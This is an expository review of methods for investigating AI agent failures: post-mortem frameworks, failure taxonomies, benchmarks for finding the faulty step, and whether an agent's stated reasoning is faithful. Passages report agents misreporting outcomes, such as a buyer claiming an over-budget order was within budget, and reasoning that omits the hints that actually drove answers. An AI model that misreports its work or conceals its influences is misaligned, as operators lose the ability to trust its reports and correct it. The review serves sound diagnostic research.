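It helps to decide in advance which failures will trigger an investigation, when nobody has a stake in calling a particular failure minor. The triggers in Google's *Postmortem Culture* include data loss, a problem that takes too long to resolve, a failure of monitoring, and an engineer having to intervene, for example by rolling back a release. The monitoring trigger suits agents well because many of their failures are silent. If a customer notices an error before the operator's checks detect it, the checks need investigating too.

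### Methods from accident investigation and software operations

Aviation investigators developed layered models of causes partly because it is easy to put all the blame on the last person to touch the controls. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) sets out the best known of these models, HFACS. It builds on *Human Error* (1990), in which the psychologist James Reason described how visible mistakes combine with dormant weaknesses in an organisation. HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.

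In the chair case, the act is the order. The preconditions might be a mislabelled price and a shortened input. The supervision failure might be that a team leader let the agent buy without an automatic budget check, and the organisational failure might be that nobody in the company was responsible for the price tool. Ezell and colleagues borrowed this approach because the levels prompt investigators to look beyond the model. However, the levels also make it easy to fill each one with something plausible, and some of the original categories, such as a pilot's fatigue, have no clear counterpart in an agent.

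Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) describes a method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory. Investigators first assemble the facts of the loss, then map the controls that should have prevented it, including what each could do and what information it received. They ask why each control failed to prevent the loss, look for flaws that affect the whole control structure, and recommend improvements.

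The office had at least two possible controls on spending outside the model: a budget check in the scaffolding and the manager's approval. An investigator using CAST would ask why approving the order looked reasonable to the manager at the time. If her screen left out the tax, telling her to be more careful will not help, but changing the screen might. The method suits agents because investigators can use it without assuming that some part broke, so it can deal with cases like the maintenance assistant's superseded procedure.

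HFACS and CAST are good for finding more possible causes, but neither establishes that a cause made a difference in a particular case. Investigators should therefore treat the results as rival explanations and state what each one predicts.

Google's engineers adopted the blameless post-mortem so that people would not hide problems. It is still useful when the mistake was an agent's, because people wrote the prompt, connected the price tool and clicked "approve", and they often know things that no log contains. Blaming the agent can also become a way to avoid asking them. Blamelessness applies to how an organisation learns what happened, and does not settle who should pay for the chairs.

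Many safety researchers object to the phrase "root cause". In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argues that serious failures need several faults at once, none sufficient alone, and that people single one out more from a social need for blame than from technical understanding. Leveson warns that finding a root cause gives an illusion of control, because an organisation fixes that one cause and then has a slightly different accident. In defence of the term, operators have to choose what to fix first, and many engineers who say "root causes" mean more than one. The objection is strongest when an investigation stops at the first cause that somebody could fix.

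"Five whys" is a popular way of searching for a root cause. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production methods, gives a well-known example in *Toyota Production System* (1988). A machine stopped because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because a bearing lacked oil, and the bearing lacked oil because a pump was failing. The pump was failing because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because there was no strainer to keep out metal scrap. Replacing only the fuse would not have kept the machine running for long.

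Card (2017) objects in *The problem with '5 whys'* that the method forces investigators down a single path and assumes that the most distant cause is the best place to act. Two people investigating the chairs could easily produce different chains, which could both be right but would each miss half the remedy. One person might trace the missing tax to the price tool, and then to a supplier's undocumented change. The other might ask why nothing compared the final total with the limit, and trace that to a rushed launch.

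Each causal step in an explanation of a failure is a hypothesis. If an explanation has five steps, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, the whole explanation has a 33% chance.

### MAST and the limits of failure labels

An investigation can also start from a failure taxonomy, a list of named kinds of failure. The best known for agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) from systems in which several agents work together.

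Six experts studied 150 trajectories using grounded theory, a social science method. They started without fixed categories, noted what went wrong, and grouped and revised their notes as they read more. Over three rounds, annotators then labelled the same trajectories independently, compared results and sharpened the category definitions. Their final Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

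The result was 14 failure modes in three groups. Five concern system design, such as repeating steps or not recognising when to stop. Six concern misalignment between agents, such as an agent ignoring another's input or acting against its own stated reasoning. Three concern verification: stopping too early, checking too little, and checking wrongly. The team then had an AI model apply the labels and assembled a dataset of 1,642 trajectories. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model was 94% accurate against the experts' labels, with a kappa of 0.77.

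These figures show that people, and to a lesser extent a model, can apply the labels consistently, but not that the labels identify causes. Cemri and colleagues note that similar surface behaviour can have different root causes.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used MAST to label 310 runs in which single agents looked for the causes of cloud outages. Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of the true causes on average, Kimi K2 28.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.4%. The weaker models also had more kinds of failure in each failed run, with an average of 4.7 different failure modes for Kimi and 5.3 for GPT-OSS, compared with 2.6 for Gemini. GPT-OSS lost track of earlier messages in 24% of its runs, and Gemini never did.

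The most instructive part of the study is its comparison with successful runs. Step repetition appeared in more than 90% of Kimi's successes, which makes sense because an engineer may also check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Jha and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the IBM and Berkeley group, give rates for the same three models:

| Label | Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
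|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Incorrect verification | Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| Incorrect verification | GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |
| Step repetition | Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 71% |

Repetition was more common in Gemini's successful runs than in its failed ones, where it appeared in 59%. Somebody who read only the failures would not know this and might well install a loop detector. *Ask Your Advisor* applies MAST only to failed runs, so its counts can describe failures but not show which labels distinguish them from successes.

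Incorrect verification distinguishes failures from successes, but that does not make it the cause of the failures. The label partly restates the outcome, because if an agent checks a wrong answer and accepts it, the check was incorrect almost by definition. Hard tasks may also cause both wrong answers and bad checks. The label also covers different mechanisms. The purchasing agent might compare €6,000 with €6,000 because the price tool returned a misleading figure, or it might never look at the total. A better price tool would fix only the first problem.

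Sebin and colleagues show how hard it can be to separate fatal flaws from recoverable ones. They first call incorrect verification the most prominent fatal flaw, but later list it among the flaws from which a run can recover. They recommend requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may declare success. This is worth trying, but they do not report rerunning these agents with that requirement.

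The labels have other limits. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges given the same inputs and definitions could disagree about the detailed reason for a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three MAST modes, including step repetition, assume a shared process and do not arise between agents that each keep their own context. Labels are useful for counting failures and choosing which runs to read, but a post-mortem that records "incorrect verification" still needs to explain how the verification went wrong.

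### How AI investigators go wrong

An operator may hand the investigation to an AI model. Three 2026 studies tested AI investigators on faults in cloud software, where the researchers knew the right answer. They are a study by Riddell and colleagues, *Cloud-OpsBench* by Wang, Yu and colleagues, and *Beyond Fault Localization* by Lu, Fang and colleagues.

| Study | Faults and runs | Investigators | Correct diagnoses |
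|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | 300 faults in two systems, 48,000 runs | Six open models, working in up to three ways | At best 36% in one system and 9% in the other, with three guesses allowed |
| Wang and colleagues | 754 faults of 57 types in two systems | Eleven models in the same simple agent | 59% and 49% on average, at best 78% and 68% |
| Lu and colleagues | 500 faults in one system, 5,000 runs | Nine agent designs with the model Qwen3.5-Plus, and one of them also with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43–80% with Qwen, 90% with Claude |

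The percentages are not comparable across studies because Lu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it named the right service, whereas the other two studies also required the right type of fault. Stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages may have improved. The kinds of mistake are more informative, and human investigators will recognise them.

One mistake is to fix on the first plausible cause. Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 label 3,073 of the investigations for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when any one of four failures was present than when it was absent: anchoring on an early explanation, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a belief that later evidence contradicted. This is a correlation, and difficult faults may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answers.

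An experiment by Jha and colleagues gives more direct evidence that early impressions matter. They reordered the information given to AI investigators, without adding any, so that it led from the symptoms towards the cause. The share of faults that a model diagnosed correctly in most of its attempts rose by 14–70%, depending on the model. The researchers had to know the cause to arrange the evidence this way, so an operator who is still looking for it cannot use the same method. But the result is a good reason to collect the evidence before settling on an explanation.

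Stopping early is another common mistake, and a correct answer can hide it. For each fault, Wang and colleagues defined the facts an investigator would need to confirm the cause, and accepted different ways of finding them. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of these facts in 33.1% of cases in one system and 29.4% in the other. It was right in 68% of cases in each system, so close to half of its correct diagnoses lacked full support.

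In one case, a service's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed a delay in the program code but never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. If the cause had been an overloaded processor, the agent might have given the same answer from the same evidence.

To check whether their standard was too strict, the researchers manually audited 100 investigations in which one of three models had reached the right answer with incomplete evidence. In 73%, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source. In 22%, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. Only 5% had established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had not foreseen.

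Investigators can also create misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues describe agents testing a connection to a service on the wrong port, which is like dialling the wrong extension. The connection fails, and the agent may mistake this for a symptom of the original fault. The researchers found this in a hand-picked set of failures, so how often it happens is unknown. Replaying the chair order against today's catalogue carries the same risk.

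Lu and colleagues looked for missing steps in 154 wrong diagnoses by one agent design, 104 with Qwen and 50 with Claude. The agent had not compared the incident with a healthy period in 52% of Qwen's failures and 26% of Claude's. In 68% of Qwen's failures and 54% of Claude's, it had asserted that a fault spread from one service to another without testing that link. It had treated silence or missing data as a sign of health in 44% and 30%, respectively. A diagnosis can be correct despite such lapses, but on a second set of faults, correct diagnoses averaged 0.71 lapses and wrong ones 3.29.

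Longer investigations were not generally better. In the study by Lu and colleagues, agents that investigated step by step took more rounds when they failed than when they succeeded. Wang and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-8B averaged nearly 16 steps but gathered complete evidence in only 19% of cases in one system, partly because 45% of its queries repeated earlier ones. GLM-5.1 took about 8 steps and gathered complete evidence in 65% of cases. When a severe failure justifies more effort, investigators should use it for checks they have not yet done.

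No published trial seems to have tested the whole sequence of opening steps on agent failures. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who turned their list of lapses into a set of checks. Before investigating, the agent received a list of commonly skipped steps and an overview of the available data. Before answering, it had to reconcile its conclusion with the evidence. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent design, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. In the combination run five times, it rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. The overview and the checks each contributed about half of that gain, but the experiment doesn't show which individual checks mattered. Agents still misread what the data meant in 13.6% of runs with the checks, compared with 11.8% without them.

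## How reliably can the faulty step be found by reading the transcript?

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that introduced a failure. Most published methods use an AI model to identify the step by reading the transcript of the failed run. They do not run the agent again, which saves compute but leaves their answers untested. In the best results from late 2026, such a method found the exact step in about half of a set of natural failures, and in 80% of a set that researchers had created by planting errors.

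### The decisive error

The decisive error in a failed run is the earliest mistake whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. Correcting it leaves the earlier steps unchanged, but the later steps can change in response. The responsible agent is the one that made the mistake. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a set of test cases with known answers), and its successor.

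Suppose three agents share the chair order: a planner, a searcher and a buyer. The limit is still €6,000 for 40 chairs, including 21% tax.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it have saved the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for 40 chairs for at most €6,000, tax included | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds model A at €150 and the plainer model B at €120, both before tax | Nothing to correct |
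| 3 | Searcher | Reports that both prices include tax | Yes. Model A would cost €7,260, so the planner would choose model B at €5,808 |
| 4 | Planner | Multiplies €150 by 40 and approves model A | Follows from step 3 |
| 5 | Buyer | Orders 40 of model A | Follows from step 4 |
| 6 | Buyer | Reports an order within budget, although the supplier's confirmation shows €7,260 | No. The order has already gone out |

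Steps 3 and 6 are both wrong, but only a correct step 3 would have kept the order within budget. Step 3 is therefore the decisive error, and the searcher is the responsible agent. Someone who blamed step 2 would name the right agent but the wrong step, and might rebuild the search when the fault was in the summary of its results.

The "yes" beside step 3 is a prediction. The planner might have bought model A anyway, and nobody can tell by reading the transcript. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attribution requires making the change and running the agent.

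Researchers usually report agent accuracy and step accuracy separately. Agent accuracy tends to be higher because a run has fewer agents than steps, and a reader can pick the right agent for the wrong reason. In one test in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long runs but the right step in only 35.7%. Naming the agent doesn't help an operator that runs only one, and an operator that runs several still needs to know the step before deciding what to repair.

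### Who&When and its three reading strategies

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The tasks are questions that take several steps to answer, often with web searches. Software assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 runs come from a team that people designed, and average about 29 steps. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error in each run.

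The benchmark came with three strategies for using a model to read the transcript. In the all-at-once strategy, the model receives the whole transcript and identifies the faulty step, but it may miss details in a long text. In the step-by-step strategy, it receives one more step at a time and judges whether the failure has occurred yet, so it has to judge each step before seeing what that step led to. In binary search, it chooses the half of the transcript that contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. If the first choice is wrong, it can no longer find the right step.

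The first results were poor. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the leading reasoning models of the time found the right step in less than 15% of cases. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the three strategies with GPT-4o on half of the benchmark. On short runs, all-at-once reading found 14.8% of the errors, step-by-step reading 20.6% and binary search 22.2%. On long runs, the figures were 6.9%, 13.8% and 4.6%. A random guess in a nine-step run would be right 11% of the time.

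### Scores in late 2026

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark that supplements Who&When. They replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, injected an error there and let the agents continue. They kept a run only if the injected error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error, in text, images and video.

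This gives the labels a much firmer basis than an annotator's opinion, although agents vary between runs, so a few of these runs might have failed without the planted error. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because each run contains one deliberate mistake in work that was otherwise going well, while natural failures may combine several small mistakes.

The table compares simple prompting with three more elaborate methods: FALAT (Rafi and colleagues), SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) and DeFA (Deng and colleagues). The results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Zheng and colleagues.

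| Reader | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best simple strategy for each length | Who&When, short / long | Not reported | 22.2% / 13.8% |
| FALAT, with MiniMax 2.5 / DeepSeek V3.2 | Who&When, short / long | 68.0% / 73.0% | 46.0% / 29.1% |
| SOAP, with Qwen3.5-9B | Who&When, short / long | Not reported | 47.6% / 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | Who&When, short / long | 65.1% / 67.9% | 52.4% / 35.7% |
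| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | Who&When, short / long | 61.9% / 78.6% | 46.0% / 39.3% |
| GLM-5.2, all at once | Who&When, all 184 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2, all at once | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the test sets were small. Judging by the percentages Zheng and colleagues report, there were 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes the score for that set by 3.6 percentage points. But GPT-5.6 Terra with a simple prompt did better on both sets than FALAT did with weaker models, which suggests that an operator should try a strong model before building a complex method around a weak one. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

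GLM-5.2, reading the whole transcript at once, scored 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. Part of the gap comes from near misses on Who&When, where its answer was within one step of the label in 46.7% of runs and within three steps in 68.5%. DeFA's corresponding figures were 57.1% and 71.7%. DeFA, the more elaborate method, is much better at finding the exact step but barely better at getting within three steps of it.

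Planted errors in a single agent's run are the easiest to find. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro from its test because attribution on them was "nearly saturated". An operator should not expect the same accuracy on its own failures. Rahman and colleagues found that many natural failures have no single deciding mistake, and a planted-error benchmark contains no such runs.

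Finding the faulty step is also easier than identifying what went wrong in it. On the 300 text runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 identified the right step 80.3% of the time but the right kind of error only 41.0%. An operator could therefore learn which step was faulty but get the wrong explanation of the error.

Many of the runs behind these scores come from old agents. The Who&When runs date from 2025 at the latest. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has newer runs: 400 customer service runs by DeepSeek-Reasoner, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, and 86 software engineering runs by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The software runs average about 120 steps, four times as many as the long runs in Who&When. The labels are again opinions, because annotators judged whether a correction would have worked without trying it. Annotators also saw AI models' suggestions before choosing labels, which could make the labels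 agree with AI readers more often than independent labels would.

### AgentRx: turning rules into checks

One way to help a model read a long transcript is to check the steps against explicit rules first. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this in four stages.

1. AgentRx converts the log into a standard format, so that the same checks work for different agent systems.
2. A model writes constraints, which are rules that the run should obey. Some come from the tool descriptions and the operator's policies and apply to every run. Others come from the task and from what has happened so far in this run. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives the example that an agent must not delete data without the user's confirmation.
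3. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. Ordinary code checks exact matters such as whether two numbers agree, and a model checks matters of meaning. AgentRx logs every violation with the step and the evidence.
4. A model reads the transcript, the log and a checklist of nine kinds of failure. It then names the first failure from which the run did not recover, and its kind.

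In one run, a shop's agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that the number must match the tool's response, recounted the options and logged a violation. For the chair order, a constraint could have the guard "the searcher reports a price" and the assertion "the report and the catalogue agree about tax". Step 3 would violate this constraint, and step 6 would violate a similar one about the supplier's confirmation. The model would then have to identify which violation explains the overspending.

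Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs that people had labelled. Adding the log of violations raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% in customer service runs and from 51.9% to 61.5% in a mixed set. In cloud incident runs and the long web and file runs, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, about as much as scores varied between repetitions. Deng and colleagues compared AgentRx with all-at-once reading, using three other models. On Who&When, AgentRx scored 36–40%, clearly better than the 15–18% for all-at-once reading. On Who&When Pro, AgentRx was no better overall, scoring 64–69% while all-at-once reading scored 68–72%.

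A real violation can still point to the wrong cause. In one run, the agent coordinating the team treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and planned around it. A safety filter blocked a request at step 51, and AgentRx identified the filter as the cause, although the block was a later symptom. In another run, a database connection had failed, but most of the logged violations concerned how the agent had written its query.

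AgentRx was worst at a kind of failure that matters for judging who is at fault. In 13 of the 39 customer service failures, annotators decided that the agent had lacked information it needed from the user. AgentRx classified none of these correctly, even with both the checklist and the log. An operator using it to count causes would find no unclear requests and too many agent mistakes.

Constraints also can't reveal a fact missing from the log. If the catalogue itself had labelled €150 as a price with tax, the searcher's report would agree with it, and step 3 would pass. Chen, Wang and colleagues object in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks show only what agents wrote and omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging. Zheng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that complete traces can substantially improve accuracy.

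### Dependency tracing: following an error back to its source

The most noticeable error in a transcript often results from an earlier one. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In their example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and makes failed attempts to recover in the following steps. A reader who scores each step separately may mistake one of those attempts for the original error.

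Dependency tracing deals with this by recording which earlier outputs each step used. FALAT begins by having a model describe how the task should go. The model is given the question, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between, so that the agents' reasoning does not influence the description. FALAT then summarises the run at several levels of detail and marks steps that depart from the description.

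Next, the model labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, ignore it, correct it or introduce a new error, and some steps affect nothing that follows. In the chair order, step 4 builds on step 3, so suspicion moves back to step 3. Step 3 contradicts what the search found at step 2, so it introduces a new error. Step 6 comes after the order was placed and cannot have caused it.

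FALAT keeps the three strongest candidates. For each, the model judges whether correcting the step would have produced the right result, and FALAT selects the earliest that passes. Finally, the model compares this step with up to two neighbours on either side, arguing for and against each, in case it accepted a plausible step too quickly.

DeFA works similarly but first builds a map of the whole run, including links implied by how the agents communicate, such as the link between a request and its result. In one Who&When run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the domestic ranking at step 12, and another compared the lists at step 16. The answer given at step 19 was five, but the correct count was six. The table from step 12 correctly put *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the agent comparing the lists replaced it with *Wonder Woman 1984*, the film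 ranked just below it. DeFA followed the links from step 12 to 16 to 19 and identified step 16 as the faulty step because its input was correct and its output was wrong. The human annotator had also chosen step 16.

When Rafi and colleagues removed the link labels from FALAT, its step accuracy fell by 4.7 points on short runs and 3.4 on long ones. Removing the summaries lowered it by 10.3 and 5.0 points. Much of FALAT's success therefore comes from organising a long text. On the long runs, its best score for finding the exact labelled step was 29.1%, but one version came within five steps of it in 53.4% of cases. The method assumes that a few steps decided the failure, and Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when errors interact across the run.

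### Methods that train without labelled steps

Annotators for AgentRx took an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run to label steps. Two recent methods avoid most of this labelling by using a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing each step) instead of asking it for an answer.

OAT, by Yeh and colleagues, learns only from successful runs, which operators usually have many of. It learns how the internal activity normally changes from step to step, then flags steps in a failed run that depart from that pattern. After training on 100 successful runs, it was 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting methods and more accurate at identifying sets of faulty steps. However, an unusual step is not necessarily wrong. In a test by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues that required identifying the one exact faulty step, OAT with Qwen3.5-9B found only 16.7% of errors in the short Who&When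 runs and 10.1% in the long ones.

SOAP learns from failed runs that have no label for the faulty step. It scores each step by how much it differs from the common patterns in those runs, then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps that received the most attention from the model. This is a form of dependency tracing that takes little compute. SOAP still needs some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose its settings. That is only about a dozen of the long Who&When runs, but an operator would have to label runs from its own agent.

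### Why prompting a model may miss what it has noticed

Zheng and colleagues investigated whether models that name the wrong step lack the relevant information or fail to use it. They studied seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For each model, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the faulty step from the model's internal activity.

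The probes beat the best prompting strategy on both halves of Who&When for all seven models. On the short runs, Qwen 2.5 7B identified the right step at most 14.3% of the time when prompted, while a probe of the same model identified it 47.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers.

Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text influences the next word, concentrated on the faulty step, while other heads had more influence on the answer. The researchers then fed the step that the first set concentrated on into the second set, a technique they call grafting. This improved on the best prompting score in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark half. For Qwen 7B on short runs, accuracy rose to 30.2%.

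The grafting results are good evidence that the models had some unused information. The probe results are harder to interpret, because the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. A probe could learn the annotators' habits, such as a preference for certain kinds of step, without detecting the error itself. The finding may not apply to large models. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a simple prompt, reached 52.4% on the short runs, above every probe of a small model. Operators that rent their models could not use grafting.

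### Is there always one correct step?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that low scores are due more to the benchmarks than to the models. A benchmark that accepts only one step per run marks every other answer wrong, even if an expert would defend it. For the study, three experts with between five and more than ten years' experience in AI independently examined 289 failed runs and marked every step that helped to cause the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anybody marked. Two agreed on 27.8%, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert.

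The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. Reviewers could disagree about the chairs in the same way. One who thinks a buyer should always get a written quote before ordering would mark step 5, while another might mark step 1 because the planner never asked for a total price.

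Benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which Who&When marks a step as faulty even though the agents recovered from it by switching to another tool. AgentRx's annotators chose a later step, where an agent invented a file path and the run did not recover.

A defender of single labels could reply that the experts answered a broader question. They marked every harmful step, whereas the decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have been enough to prevent the failure. People can agree on a narrower question if they share rules. Three AgentRx annotators who used the same checklist had an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, although this measured agreement on the kind of failure rather than the faulty step. In Who&When Pro, the faulty step is known because researchers inserted the error there.

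Better methods have also raised accuracy against the same human labels. With the same model, DeFA matched 52.7% of the Who&When labels, while all-at-once reading matched 17.9%. If the labels were mostly arbitrary, a better reading method could not have raised accuracy so much. Ambiguity therefore does not explain all of the low scores, although In and colleagues are right that exact step accuracy understates what models can do.

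The definition has two weaknesses that careful labelling cannot remove. First, any one of several corrections may be enough to make the run succeed. A correct report at step 3 would have saved the chair order, and so would a quote at step 5. Choosing the earliest is a convention, and the later step may be a better place for a safeguard. Second, there may be no single step whose correction is enough. If the buyer had also sent the chairs to the wrong address, correcting the price alone would not have made the run succeed, so it would have no decisive error. Yeh and colleagues therefore look for a set of steps that were wrong, contributed to the failure and were never put right. Rafi and colleagues define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough, although they test FALAT mainly on single steps.

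### What operators can use these tools for

The tools are most useful for deciding what to read first. In a run of 120 steps, a shortlist saves time even if the tools often name the wrong step. In and colleagues recommend collecting several readings from models of different families and ranking steps by how many readings mark them. In their tests, combining three models ranked steps better than repeated readings by any one of them. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) explores a more formal version, conformal prediction, which uses past cases to decide how long a shortlist must be to include the faulty step at a chosen rate. That rate is reliable only if new failures resemble the past cases.

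Operators can also use attribution to sort large numbers of failures. It cost Barke and colleagues about $0.05 per run with a plain reading by GPT-5, and $0.18 with the cheaper version of AgentRx. If the tool attributes 60 out of 100 failures to the searcher's summaries, somebody should examine those summaries. But the count is not an estimate of how often the summaries were at fault, because a tool can make the same mistake every time, as AgentRx did with unclear requests.

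Blaming the wrong step does less harm when the operator tests the resulting change. When Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, the agents scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher on later tasks than when the system received its usual feedback. So the diagnoses were useful on average, even if some were wrong.

Before relying on a tool, operators can measure its accuracy on their own agents using the method of Who&When Pro. They would plant known errors in copies of successful runs and see how often the tool finds them. This will probably overstate the tool's accuracy, so operators should also include some past failures whose causes they have already established by testing.

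Organisations should not decide who pays for a failure, or present its cause as established in a post-mortem, from a reading of the transcript alone. A tool with the best published accuracy on natural failures would name the wrong step in about 47 of 100 such failures. The named step is a hypothesis, useful mainly for deciding where to restart the agent and what to change.

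## Can the agent say why it failed?

An operator investigating a failed run can also ask the agent what went wrong. The answer, called a self-explanation, takes seconds to get and usually sounds reasonable. It is sometimes right, and it can suggest causes that nobody had considered. But self-explanations often leave out what changed the model's behaviour, and they can justify a wrong action as fluently as a right one.

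### Three accounts of one action

People use "the agent's explanation" for three kinds of text, which draw on different information.

Stated reasoning is what the model writes before it acts, such as "40 × €150 = €6,000, within the limit". It may have helped produce the action, and hindsight cannot have shaped it.

A same-session explanation comes later, for example when the manager replies to the closing message and asks why the chairs cost €7,260. The model writes it from the conversation so far, which now includes her complaint, and has no separate memory of the decision. But processing the same conversation again recreates much of the same internal activity, so the model might be able to detect something there that an outsider could not.

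A fresh-copy explanation comes from a new session in which somebody gives the model the log and asks why the agent acted as it did. This copy has only the log and the question, so its account is another reading of the log, even if it is written in the first person.

An agent asked to explain a failure in the same session may no longer have its earlier reasoning in its input, which would leave it less to draw on than the manager assumes. If the reasoning is gone, an answer that begins "I assumed that…" is a reconstruction. Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension* describes a default setting that strips earlier reasoning from the history of Qwen3 models. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers Claude models up to version 4.5, Anthropic's interface automatically ignores reasoning from previous turns. In Amazon's own agent service, operators have to switch removal on, according to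 AWS's *excludePreviousThinkingSteps*.

Investigators may not have the agent's reasoning either. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides it unless the operator asks for summaries, so an operator that wants summaries as evidence has to request them before anything fails.

### Does stated reasoning show what drove the action?

Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer. They ask the model the same question with and without a remark such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers B only when the remark is included, the remark changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the hint changes the answer but the reasoning stays nearly the same and never acknowledges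 the hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models used planted hints, they acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

In an operator's system, a stale memory note or a supplier's sales text could have the same effect as a hint. Even if the note about a €7,500 limit influenced the purchasing agent, the agent's reasoning might contain only arithmetic. An investigator therefore can't rule out the note just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

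The reasoning can also include steps that did not affect the answer. In one test in *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to accept a premise denying that humans cause climate change. Its final answer was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the reasoning justified the answer after the fact. The model may instead have corrected a planted falsehood, as a user would want. Under either interpretation, the answer did not depend on that step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites related work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

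A model's conclusion sometimes contradicts its own reasoning steps. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model Gemma 3 27B explained a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It traced the arithmetic correctly, then gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the maximum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Someone reading the correct arithmetic would have had little reason to suspect the names.

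Stated reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found such reasoning tends to be faithful. An agent making a long purchase with many prices to compare probably relies more on written intermediate results than a model answering a multiple-choice question does.

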